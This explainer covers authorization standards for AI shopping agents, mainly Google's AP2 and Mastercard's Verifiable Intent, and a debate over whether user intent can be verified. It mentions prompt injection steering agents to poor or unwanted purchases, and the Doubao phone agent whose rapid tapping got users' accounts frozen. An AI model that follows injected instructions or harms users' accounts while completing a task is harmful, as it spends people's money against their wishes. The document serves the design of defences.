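# Machine-readable authorization conditions for AI agents acting on uncertain human intent

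## Why does an AI agent need written conditions before it can pay?

An authorization condition is a rule that software can test to decide whether to permit an action. For example, a program can apply the rule "Spend no more than $1,000" by checking the price. Computers have long used such rules to control who may open a file or log in to a network. Since 2025, technology companies and card networks have been writing them for AI agents that people ask to buy things with their money. People make these requests in ordinary words, leave things out, use terms like "nice" or "close", and sometimes change their minds before the purchase goes through, but the payment system still has to either approve or decline the purchase.

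A shopping agent is a program, built around a language model, that buys things for a user with the user's money. It searches shops, fills the cart, enters the delivery and payment details and checks out. For Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier* (2026), reporters gave $200 to Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, to buy gifts for five fictional relatives. Muse asked about the recipients, suggested gifts and sought approval before completing purchases. It bought five items, including $68 Nike sneakers and $33.73 headphones, but failed at the last step 11 times, partly because some retailers do not accept purchases by outside agents.

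When the reporters wanted athletic shoes, Muse set its own $60 limit to stay within the overall budget and then offered only Skechers. Nike and Adidas came up only after the reporters prompted it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. The agent had turned a loose request into a condition, and either that condition or the way the agent searched under it narrowed the choices the user saw.

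### What a click used to prove

For decades, the payment system had little need to interpret what buyers wanted. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez (2026), describes the tap of a card or the click on "buy" as a visible sign of intent that every party understood. The click was clear because shoppers made it while looking at the item and its price on the shop's own page or app, so it showed both their choice of product and their consent to the charge.

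An AI agent can click a shop's buy button for a user. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of sales data from a fraud-prevention company, describes how Muse and several other agents browse, fill in forms and pay on a shop's ordinary pages, much as a shopper would. The shop still receives a click, but the click no longer shows that the user saw this item at this price, or was present at the time.

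In 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for payments made by AI agents. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists three things that are missing when an agent pays: proof that the user authorized the particular purchase, assurance for the merchant that the agent's request matches what the user wanted, and clarity about who is accountable if it does not. Ordinary card data does not provide these. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card networks and card-issuing banks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do.

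Proving the agent's identity would help with only part of the problem. Authentication establishes who is acting, while authorization establishes what that party may do. A correctly identified agent, working for a correctly identified user, could still buy 200 tickets when the user wanted two. Forter mentions two existing tools for authentication, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and a method called Web Bot Auth, both of which let an agent prove who it is with every request. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, treats agent authentication and verifiable user instructions as separate pieces of work.

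### Why not let the model decide?

A language model could in principle check whether the cart matches the request, but it builds its output from probabilities, so the same request can produce different results on different runs. Ordinary payment software is deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same answer every time.

A test Visa published in November 2026 gives some idea of the size of this effect. It gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a TV for a customer who leaves several requirements unsaid. The models passed 57.2% of attempts but passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. The two figures would be equal for a deterministic program given identical conversations, because it would pass or fail all three attempts at a task. Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, or roughly 23 in every 100 runs overall.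 The test stops before checkout and payment, so it measures the agent's judgement about what to buy, which is not visible to a payment system.

AP2 therefore lets the agent propose conditions and look for products, but requires that validation run in deterministic code rather than in the model. This only makes validation consistent, since code will apply a badly chosen limit as reliably as a good one.

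AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, because the agent carries the user's permission from one party to the next and could alter it on the way. AP2 guards against this with two standard tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a value computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key signed exactly that text, and the check fails if someone changes "$1,000" to "$7,000". A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, so a record that contains the hash of a shopping cart refers only to that cart.

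A payment token replaces the card number and works only within set limits, such as a single purchase. It lets the agent pay without holding the card number. Google Cloud's Shir Meir Lador (2025) describes this as critical in *Agent Factory Recap*.

With these tools a company can build a mandate, which is a signed digital record of what the user permits an agent to buy or pay. Each testable authorization condition in the mandate, such as a maximum amount, is called a constraint. The signature proves that the key holder approved the text, but not that they read it properly.

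### Two tickets, close to the stage

AP2 has a standard example of a request that an agent might receive. The user wants two tickets to a particular concert as soon as they become available, asks the agent to "make sure we're close to the main stage", and sets a limit of $1,000. (In the version that Lador told in 2025 the limit was $200, and the worry was an agent that comes back with a lifetime supply of rubber ducks.)

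Two parts of the request are exact. A program can count the tickets in a cart and compare the total with 1,000. The concert also becomes exact once someone has matched "this concert" to an event and a date. The timing is clear enough too, and it is the reason for using an agent, because tickets for a popular show can sell out before the user can act.

"Close to the main stage," by contrast, might mean the first ten rows, anywhere on the floor, or a side block that is near the stage but has a poor view of it. Two fans could reasonably disagree about the same seat. Someone could use a venue map to translate the phrase into a list of sections, but they would have to decide which sections count. Payment companies already treat such wording as a risk. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would in future protect eligible cardholders against charges that result from an agent's error.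 ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may fail where the intent is subjective, and the company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

The request also leaves some things unstated. Suppose the tickets cost $480 each, or $960 together, and the seller adds a fee of $35 per ticket. The tickets are under the limit, but the total charge of $1,030 is over it, and the user didn't specify which amount the limit applies to. The user also didn't mention refunds or resale sites, where tickets may be "available" within minutes at a much higher price. The word "we're" suggests that the two seats should be together, though the user did not ask for that. All of this is part of the user's intent, which is what the user wants from the purchase, whether stated or not, but only some of it can become a constraint.

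### From request to dispute

Say the user makes the request on Monday and the tickets go on sale on Friday at ten. The agent first turns the request into proposed conditions: this event, two tickets, at most $1,000, perhaps a list of sections. Under AP2, it must repeat back what it thinks the user expects it to buy, and the user must approve. The user does this with a fingerprint or something similar on a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, so that the agent cannot show one set of terms and collect a signature on another. The result is an open mandate, which sets limits before anyone knows the exact purchase.

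A user who approves only the limits on a purchase in advance can then leave. AP2 calls such a purchase "human not present". If the user waits and approves the exact cart, the purchase is "human present".

On Friday the agent finds two seats and assembles a cart. The merchant signs the cart, and the agent produces a closed mandate, which refers to that one cart and its payment. Several parties, including the merchant and the company that supplies the payment token, verify the mandate before they act on it. Each verifier returns a receipt, a signed statement that it accepted or rejected the mandate. A merchant who cannot tell whether the seats meet the request may force the user to come back and confirm.

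If the user complains on Saturday that the seats are behind a pillar, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved and what each party checked. They do not settle the complaint, and AP2's specification does not cover how to resolve disputes.

### How the standards came about

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. More than 60 merchants and financial institutions backed it (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI*, 2025), and its partners included the crypto exchange Coinbase and the software company Salesforce (Weiss, *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*, 2025). The first version had an "intent mandate" for purchases made while the user was absent and a "cart mandate" for purchases the user was present to approve.

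On 5 March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a format it developed with Google for tamper-resistant records of what a user authorized. It overlaps a good deal with AP2. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how they represent and verify that consent as evidence.

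On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, a neutral standards body, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. It said a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa would develop them into specifications for agent-initiated commerce. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* accompanied the release of AP2 version 0.2, which replaced the earlier intent and cart mandates with open and closed ones. Google promoted the new version's support for purchases made while the user is absent, using the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

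Other bodies have continued to publish frameworks. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, released a draft for comment until 30 September 2026. It deals mainly with lasting permissions, such as a recurring purchase or a budget shared by several purchases, where the parties need a shared record of how much remains. American Express published a scheme called Intent Intelligence on 13 October, with no live integrations at that point, ABC Money reports. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, described the whole field as a patchwork, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

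### How much agents buy in late 2026

Purchases by AI agents have grown rapidly from almost nothing but remain a tiny part of online trade. On Forter's network of merchants, agents' orders from 26 to 30 November 2026 were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing The New York Times, puts agents' orders through Link, the payment company Stripe's digital wallet, at $20 million from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same period in 2025.

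Link is only one wallet, but broader estimates are also low. The German market report *KI-Agenten gehen einkaufen* cites the payment company Adyen, which puts agents' share of transactions below 0.5%. The consultancy Bain, cited in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), estimates that agents make 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and account for 0.2% of their value. The sources disagree on whether agents' purchases are more or less expensive than usual. Bain's percentages imply that an agent's order is worth about half the usual amount, whereas Forter found an average of $218 for agents and $98 for direct purchases. Forter counts only its own merchants, which may explain the difference.

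The much larger numbers in circulation usually measure something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to retail sites, but Forter points out that this traffic consists of shoppers who click through from an AI assistant. Most of them presumably place their own orders.

For written conditions, the route an order takes matters more than how many orders agents place. An agent can order through the shop's ordinary pages or through a commerce protocol, which lets the shop hand its checkout to the agent. In the week of 7 September, 15% of agents' orders on Forter's network went through ordinary pages. Muse appeared there two weeks later, and by the week of 23 November the share was 80%. The growth in agents' orders in autumn 2026 has therefore largely bypassed the protocols. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which integrates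 directly with AP2, accounted for about 2% of agents' orders in late November, and an order placed through a protocol doesn't have to carry an AP2 mandate.

Signed records of intent are in live use on a small scale. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a November test in which Mastercard and the payment platform Antom had an agent buy a cup of coffee with Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that Visa's testing programme includes more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets and, since November, more than 140 participants on the merchant side.

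Ordinary shoppers have simpler controls for now. Muse asks before it buys. Walmart lets customers set a spending limit for their agent and approve its purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). These are also authorization conditions, but they appear to be account settings at one retailer rather than a signed record that a bank could test. Few people seem ready to give AI more freedom to spend. Visa found that 23% of American consumers trust AI to handle their payments, and in a November survey by the marketing company Zeta, cited by iProUP, only 9% would let an AI buy gifts without checking them first.

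## Can a system verify what a person wanted?

The request for two concert tickets is uncertain in several ways, and asking the user a question clears up only some of them. Ambiguity, where words have two or more distinct meanings, is the easiest to resolve. If the band plays the same venue on Saturday and Sunday, "this concert" could mean either night, and one question settles it. Vagueness is harder because a vague word like "close" has no exact boundary. Row 3 is close to the stage and row 60 is not, but no specific row in between marks where "close" ends.

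Omission covers whatever the user wanted but did not mention. Floor tickets are sometimes standing-only, and a user with a bad knee might not think to rule them out. A question would settle this too, but only if the agent raises the subject. The user's aims can also conflict. The closest seats usually cost the most, and an agent that buys in the first seconds of a sale has less time to compare seats. The user asked for speed and closeness under a price limit but did not say which to give up first.

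Sometimes a user has no preference for the agent to discover, for example because they have never compared row 20 in the centre with row 5 at the far side. If the agent asks, the user will probably form a preference on the spot, and the wording of the question may influence it. Preferences also change. A user may sign a mandate for two tickets on Monday, then want only one after a friend drops out on Wednesday.

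### From probabilities to yes or no

One way to picture an agent's position is as a set of possible intents, each with a probability. Write *x* for a possible purchase, meaning one exact cart, and *i* for a possible intent. The agent gives each intent a probability P(*i*), and these add up to 1. Let f(*x*, *i*) measure how well the purchase would suit a user with that intent, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The agent's best estimate of how well the purchase matches what the user wanted is the average over all the possible intents, weighted by their probabilities:

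F(*x*) = sum over all *i* of P(*i*) × f(*x*, *i*)

A constraint is much cruder. It is a function c(*x*) that returns 1 if it permits purchase *x* and 0 if it forbids it, and a mandate permits a purchase only if every constraint returns 1. The constraints divide all possible purchases into two groups but don't record how confident anyone was about where to put the boundary.

Suppose the agent gives a 50% probability to "close" meaning anywhere on the floor, 30% to the first ten rows of the floor, and 20% to any seat near the stage with a clear view. These figures are invented, and a real agent need not calculate probabilities explicitly. For simplicity, each seat either suits an intent or doesn't. The user then signs a constraint that permits only floor seats.

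| Seats | Chance that they suit the user | Result of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, row 6, clear view | 100% | Permitted |
| Floor, row 22 | 50% | Permitted |
| Side block beside the stage, clear view | 20% | Forbidden |

A merchant that tests this constraint gets the same answer for row 6 and row 22, although row 22 has only an even chance of being what the user wanted. A stricter constraint that allowed only the first ten rows would exclude row 22, but the user would get nothing if those rows sold out. As long as the user's intent is unclear, any fixed list will either admit seats the user might not want or exclude seats they might want.

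Assigning probabilities to possible intents assumes that one of them is right. That is reasonable for "this concert", where the user presumably has a night in mind. It works less well when the user has not yet formed a preference, because there is no intent for the probabilities to describe. The right intent can also change over time if the user's wishes change.

### Permitted is not the same as wanted

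*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that people who build authorization systems use "verified" to mean two different things. One is rule conformance, which is whether an action satisfies the written constraints. The other is intent fidelity, which is how well the action matches what the user wanted. Rule conformance has a yes-or-no answer, while intent fidelity is a matter of degree. If we simplify intent fidelity to "wanted" or "unwanted", the two measures combine into four possible outcomes. The examples below assume a mandate for two floor tickets to the Saturday show, costing at most $1,000 in total.

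| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Two adjacent seats in row 6 for $940 | Two seats for $900, fifteen rows apart |
| **Forbidden** | Two adjacent seats in row 2 for $1,004, which the user would gladly have paid | Twenty VIP packages that a malicious web page tricked the agent into ordering |

A verifier can check whether a purchase was permitted, but not whether the person wanted it. It would issue the same kind of receipt for the seats in row 6 as for the two seats fifteen rows apart.

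One kind of mistake is also easier to notice than the other. A user who ends up fifteen rows from a friend will complain, but one whose agent came back without tickets may never learn about the pair for $1,004 and will probably assume that the show sold out. A company that adjusts its conditions in response to complaints will therefore hear more about conditions that were too loose than ones that were too strict.

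Many runs in Visa's shopping test ended in an unwanted purchase, but Visa did not apply mandates, so the test doesn't show how many of those purchases a constraint would have caught.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, analyses a real case in which an agent had permission for what it did and still harmed its users. In December 2025 the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent built into its system software, reportedly caused numerous WeChat and Alipay accounts to be frozen. The agent was trying to grab tickets or flash-sale goods for its users, and it tapped the screen faster than a person could (every 50 milliseconds, in *SoK*'s reconstruction), which triggered the apps' defences against bots. The phone's permission check passed because the user had given the agent control of the screen. The users wanted to keep their accounts, but few people would think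 to say so when asking for tickets.

Shi and colleagues propose that a system should score its trust in the agent's information and plan, divide that score by the risk of the action, and let the agent proceed only if the result clears a threshold. For the Doubao case they calculate 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, so their system would have blocked the taps. But they chose these values themselves, and the result is low because of the 0.2, which they assigned because the taps were less than 100 milliseconds apart. An ordinary limit on tapping speed would have stopped the agent just as well, and that limit was easy to write once someone had noticed it was missing.

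### The case against "verified intent"

Bhatia and Neuman call it a category error to describe an agent's match with the user's intent as verified. In other words, they think that intent is the wrong kind of thing to verify. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Just before an agent's action takes effect, a system can ask whether the action follows the rules and whether it is what the user wanted.
2. Anyone can later confirm the answer about the rules. If a check predicts that a charge will stay under $1,000, the card statement shows whether the prediction was right.
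3. To verify a claim is to confirm after the event that it is true.
4. Nobody can do this for intent. It has no formal definition, and only the user's state of mind could settle the matter, which nobody else can observe.
5. Systems can collect ratings and corrections afterwards, but these are noisy substitutes. They depend on how things turned out, and they measure what users will tolerate rather than what they wanted.

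A system can therefore estimate intent but never verify it. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report rule conformance as a pass or fail, and intent fidelity separately as an openly uncertain score. They also want systems to require a higher score for actions that are harder to undo. They point out that SentinelAgent, a framework for controlling chains of agents, also treats intent as the one property it can check only probabilistically.

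The third premise depends on what "verify" means. In cryptography, verifying a signature means running a test on it, usually before anything else happens, as AP2's verifiers do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) instead defines an agent's success as verifiable if it can be checked against evidence from outside the model's own account. A user's answer to "are these the seats you meant?" might well count as such evidence. But Bhatia and Neuman are worried about auditors, regulators and users, who are likely to take "verified intent" in the everyday sense, as confirmation that the user got what they wanted.

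The fourth premise combines two distinct claims, that intent is hidden and that it is undefined. The agent can't see whether the user meant Saturday or Sunday, but the user did mean one of them, so an estimate can be right or wrong and more evidence can improve it. Whether row 22 is "close" may have no definite answer, even in the user's mind. The argument is therefore stronger for vague terms and unformed preferences than for plain ambiguity.

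This problem also affects the score that Bhatia and Neuman recommend. We can check a forecaster's 70% chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days with that forecast. To check a 70% intent score the same way, we would need to know which purchases matched the users' intent, and according to the argument, nobody can know that. Bhatia and Neuman list this as an unsolved problem, but defend the score because it shows users the uncertainty. That is an improvement on "verified", but a precise-looking number that nobody has checked can also mislead people.

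### Can the user settle it?

Bhatia and Neuman are right that asking users to confirm or reject the result afterwards is an unreliable way to learn what they wanted. Someone who loved the show may give five stars to mediocre seats, and someone whose favourite singer was ill may complain about seats that were exactly what they asked for. A buyer who regrets the expense also has a reason to claim they never wanted the tickets.

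But these problems vary a lot with when and how the system asks. If a user answers "is row 22 close enough?" before the concert, the concert can't influence the answer. In a human-present purchase, the user approves the exact cart before paying, which is earlier still, although some users will approve without reading. On some points there is rarely much reason to doubt a user's rejection, such as when the agent bought tickets for Sunday and the user immediately objects that they meant Saturday. Feedback is often good evidence of what the user wanted, though not proof, and nobody is better placed than the user to give it.

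Another reply is that a signed mandate is evidence of intent. The user signs it before knowing how the purchase will turn out, so it avoids the bias that affects later ratings. Contract law also relies heavily on what people outwardly expressed, because courts can't directly observe what they intended.

The signature is better evidence of what the user wanted for some lines of the mandate than for others, depending on where each line came from. The user set the $1,000 limit, so the signature is strong evidence that they wanted to spend no more than that. The list of sections is the agent's translation of "close to the main stage", and the user's approval shows at most that the list looked acceptable on a screen, perhaps without a venue map beside it. The mandate is no evidence about matters that neither the user nor the agent raised, such as whether the two seats should be together.

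### What Rice's theorem rules out

Shi and colleagues give a different reason for thinking that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour, based on the halting problem and Rice's theorem from the theory of computation. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and no program can solve it in every case. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends this result to properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

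Shi and colleagues apply this to the property that an agent will never break a given set of permissions, whatever input it receives. Suppose a perfect checker could report whether any agent is safe in this sense. For any program M and input *w*, we could then build an agent that ignores all other input, runs M on *w*, and performs a forbidden action if M stops. In the paper the action is deleting a computer's root directory, but it could equally be buying 200 tickets. This agent breaks the rules exactly when M stops, so the checker's report would reveal whether M stops. Since M could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

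They make a similar argument about checks that take the current situation into account. A harmless-looking step may start a harmful sequence, and predicting the whole sequence leads back to the halting problem. They also argue that Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether some input will make an agent depart from its intended behaviour.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must judge any agent in advance and for every input. A merchant on Friday morning only has to check one finished cart. It can count the tickets, add up the prices and look up the sections in a fraction of a second. If the agent built around M submits an order for 200 tickets, the merchant refuses it without knowing anything about M. Likewise, a payment system that tests every charge can block any over $1,000, whatever agent submits it. Rice's theorem limits what we can find out about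 an arbitrary program, but we can still reliably enforce limits like these on what it does. We can also test a particular agent many times to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

The merchant still can't check whether the seats are "close", because nobody has specified what test to apply. If someone writes "floor sections, rows 1 to 15", the check becomes trivial. The problem is not a limit of computation, and Bhatia and Neuman accordingly state that their argument does not rest on Rice's theorem. The theorem is about well-defined properties, and they deny that intent is one.

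For payments, Shi and colleagues' result is best read as a reason to check every purchase as it happens, because nobody can certify every agent in advance. AP2 already checks purchases this way.

### What AP2 and Verifiable Intent claim to prove

Supporters of the payment protocols could answer that this dispute is misdirected, because the protocols prove only that an agent stayed within its permission, not that the user will be happy. The protocols' technical texts largely support this answer. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a mandate gives the merchant cryptographic proof that the agent is authorized to buy a particular cart. The specification does not define how the agent works out what the user wants.

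AP2's documentation also acknowledges that an attacker could use prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the agent reads, to make the agent pick poor products. It claims only that the constraints limit the damage. The concert-goer's agent, for example, could still spend up to $1,000 on two bad seats.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the draft specification for the format, similarly promises only evidence that an agent's actions were "within the scope delegated by a human user". Software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are informational. One example is a request for a racket and some balls, under $300, from a shop called Tennis Warehouse. A verifier can enforce the price and the shop, but it doesn't check whether the racket suits the player.

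AP2's specification makes a broader claim elsewhere, that constraints let a verifier check that a purchase will "match the User's intent". The verifier can only check that the purchase matches the conditions the user approved. The documentation similarly overstates the protection when it says the user's signed proof of intent prevents an agent from "hallucinating" a wrong purchase. AP2 can catch an agent that departs from the mandate after the user has signed it. But the agent also drafts the mandate, and if it misunderstood the request and the user signed anyway, the wrong purchase would pass every check.

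Mastercard's Fourez introduced Verifiable Intent by asking how we can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". Constraints are well suited to checking the "nothing more" part. How well they can verify that the agent did exactly what we asked depends on how much of the request the mandate records.

Bhatia and Neuman describe Verifiable Intent's cryptography as sound, and note that it carries the user's open-ended instructions but is not presented as enforcing them. They object to the name because it could lead people to believe that the problem of matching a purchase to a person's wishes has been solved. This objection seems fair, since AP2's own specification slips from one meaning to the other.

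In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) suggest a standard that doesn't require knowing what the user was thinking. Under this standard, every consequential action by an agent must be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. The researchers found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. Mandates help with the first two, but Verifiable Intent, like AP2, leaves dispute resolution to others.

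## How does a signed mandate carry authority from the user to the payment?

When the concert tickets go on sale on Friday, the user may be in a meeting, and the ticket seller has no direct evidence that anybody agreed to pay. AP2 provides evidence through a chain of signatures. On Monday, the user signs a set of limits together with the agent's public key. On Friday, the agent signs one exact purchase with the matching secret key. Anyone who receives both documents can check that the purchase is within the limits and that the user chose the agent who signed it.

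### The parties to a purchase

AP2 divides the work among five roles, and one company can fill several of them. For example, a shop may process its own payments, and the company behind the agent may also store the user's card details.

| Role | Job | Can it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the tickets, fills the cart, drafts the mandates | Yes, and AP2 expects it to |
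| Trusted surface | Shows the mandates to the user and collects approval | No |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token | Yes |
| Merchant | Signs the cart, checks the checkout mandate, supplies the goods | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this purchase and processes the payment | Yes |

The card network and the bank that issued the card also take part, as in any card payment.

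AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, partly because its designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection. It treats every other language model involved the same way, including a merchant's own sales agent. A merchant can let a model negotiate with customers, but deterministic code has to check the mandate.

Under AP2, mandates are necessary when a model handles the communication on at least one side of an exchange. Otherwise, standard web security is considered sufficient. Mandates are meant to limit what an agent can do whether or not it is trustworthy. AP2 leaves the choice of which agents to accept to merchants and the surrounding commerce protocol.

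### Monday: the user signs the limits

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Each kind has an open and a closed version, so buying tickets for an absent user involves four mandates.

The agent first drafts the two open mandates. The open checkout mandate might permit two floor tickets to the Saturday show from any of three sellers, and the open payment mandate might permit a charge of up to $1,000 to the user's card. The user approves both on the trusted surface, which then signs them.

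The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can use the $1,000 permission with a different shopping list. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a program that steals them can't use them without the agent's secret key.

Mandates can also expire. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task. The example mandates in its documentation, for buying limited-edition sneakers, last one hour. The concert-goer's mandates have to last from Monday until the sale on Friday, which leaves much more time for something to go wrong. The documentation suggests that agents notify users about what they are doing and let users manage their active mandates.

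The key behind the "user's" signature does not always belong to the user. AP2 describes two arrangements:

- **User credential.** An outside issuer gives the user a digital credential with its own key. Verifiers trust the issuer to ensure that the trusted surface asks for consent before it signs anything. The user can use one credential with many agents.
- **Trusted agent provider.** The company that provides the agent shows its own approval screen and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but verifiers have to decide whether to trust each company, and the company must keep the key out of the agent's reach.

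When a mandate relies on a trusted agent provider, the signature is the provider's statement that the user agreed. The open mandates in the sneaker example are of this type and have a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". If a user denies approving such a mandate, the main evidence against them comes from the company whose agent made the purchase.

### Friday: the agent signs the purchase

At ten o'clock the agent finds two adjacent seats in row 6 for $940. The purchase then goes through these steps:

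1. The merchant sends the agent a signed copy of the cart.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. It puts a hash of the signed cart in both, adds a hash that ties each closed mandate to its open version, and signs both with its own key.
3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and the limits and then releases a payment token. The credential provider may first ask the card network for a token that is restricted to this purchase.
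4. The agent sends the merchant the token along with the open and closed checkout mandates. The merchant checks that the hash matches the current cart and that the cart meets the user's conditions, then starts the payment.
5. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment mandates and confirms that they refer to the same cart.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

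The merchant checks the seats and the credential provider checks the amount, so no single verifier has to test everything. If fees raised the total to $1,030, the seats would still satisfy the checkout mandate, but the credential provider would refuse to release a token for that amount.

AP2 suggests that the language model request each signature from separate deterministic code, and that this code check the closed mandate before signing it. This way, the model doesn't need direct access to the agent's secret key.

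That code also has to prevent duplicate purchases. An agent that sent orders to two sellers at once could end up with four tickets, even though each order was within the limits. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from signing a second overlapping purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The weakness of this rule is that the agent's own software has to follow it, although AP2 otherwise assumes the agent may be hostile. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

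### When the user is there to approve

In a human-present purchase, the merchant signs the cart before the user signs anything. The trusted surface then shows the user the exact seats and price, and the user approves the closed checkout and payment mandates directly, so the purchase doesn't need open mandates or an agent signing on the user's behalf. Verifiers still receive closed mandates, but they check for a signature from the user or the agent provider and have no limits set in advance to test.

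The user also needs to know that the price on the screen came from the merchant. Under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), once a merchant and a shopping platform have agreed to use AP2, the merchant must sign every version of the checkout, and the platform must verify that signature before showing the checkout to the user. The merchant must also refuse to complete any order that lacks a checkout mandate.

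AP2's specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this process, since the user is there to see the cart. The mandates still give the parties a signed record, but they matter most when the user is away.

A purchase switches from one mode to the other if the merchant calls the user back to confirm it. AP2's *Flow Examples* also allows a credential provider to do this. Asking the user would be a sensible way to settle what "close to the main stage" means, but popular seats may sell out before the user answers. Banks can still ask for their usual extra identity checks, such as a confirmation in the banking app.

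### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses a similar chain but starts it with the user's payment card. The draft specification divides the chain into three layers, and each layer that delegates authority contains the public key for checking the next one.

| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | User's email address, last four digits of the card, public key of the user's device | About 1 year |
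| 2, user absent | User's device | Limits on the cart and payment, agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 2, user present | User's device | Exact cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 3, user absent only | Agent | Exact cart and payment | About 5 minutes |

The lifetimes get shorter as the permission gets more specific. The concert-goer's limits could last from Monday to Friday, while the agent's signature on the final purchase would be valid for only about five minutes. When the user is present, there is no third layer, because the agent only forwards what the user has signed.

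The agent splits layer 3 into two documents, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the cart for the merchant. Both contain the same hash of the cart, so an investigator can match them later even though neither company received the other's document.

In this format, the user's device always signs layer 2, whereas AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign on the user's behalf. According to an article on the FIDO Alliance's website, the user must complete a biometric check before an agent can buy anything. Kaushik describes the format as compatible with AP2 but not dependent on it, so other payment protocols could use the same evidence.

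In AP2's flow, the credential provider receives the open payment mandate when the agent is ready to pay. The American Express scheme sends the user's approved instructions to the card issuer earlier, before the agent makes a purchase, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. The scheme then creates an ID for those instructions and a token that represents the main limits. The agent can use the token to obtain a payment credential restricted to what the user approved. Because the issuer already has the limits, the agent doesn't need to supply them at checkout.

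### Older names and newer drafts

Some papers and guides still use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" from AP2's first version, v0.1. That version also had a payment mandate, which signaled to card networks and issuers that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, according to Descope, an identity software vendor.

In v0.2, the open checkout mandate roughly replaces the old intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate roughly replaces the cart mandate. The payment mandate kept its name but gained an open version with its own limits. The changes went beyond names, since AP2's plan for v0.1 listed support for human-present purchases and left many other features for later. FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' payments, warns developers that descriptions of the v0.1 mandates do not match v0.2's requirements.

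Version 0.2 appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, and the FIDO Alliance does not seem to have published its own draft yet. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payments group still has to evaluate AP2 and Verifiable Intent, so the eventual standard could differ from both.

FIDO has made more visible progress on digital wallets. Biometric Update's *FIDO sets out certification framework for digital identity wallets* describes two planned technical documents, one on how wallets should store and present credentials and another on how a wallet can identify the organization requesting them. Agents' payments could use the same kind of wallet, but neither document replaces AP2. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), a report from FIDO's annual conference, concluded that the industry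 still has to work out which evidence to require from agents and when.

### Receipts and the shared hash

In AP2, the merchant's checkout receipt gives the result, the time and, if the order succeeded, an order number. It also contains a hash of the closed checkout mandate, so nobody can pass it off as a receipt for another purchase. The payment receipt does the same for the payment mandate and can include confirmation numbers from the payment processor and the card network.

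After a successful purchase, the agent stores the open mandate, the closed mandate and the receipt together. It also reduces what the open mandate still permits. If the mandate was for a single purchase, the agent usually can't use it again.

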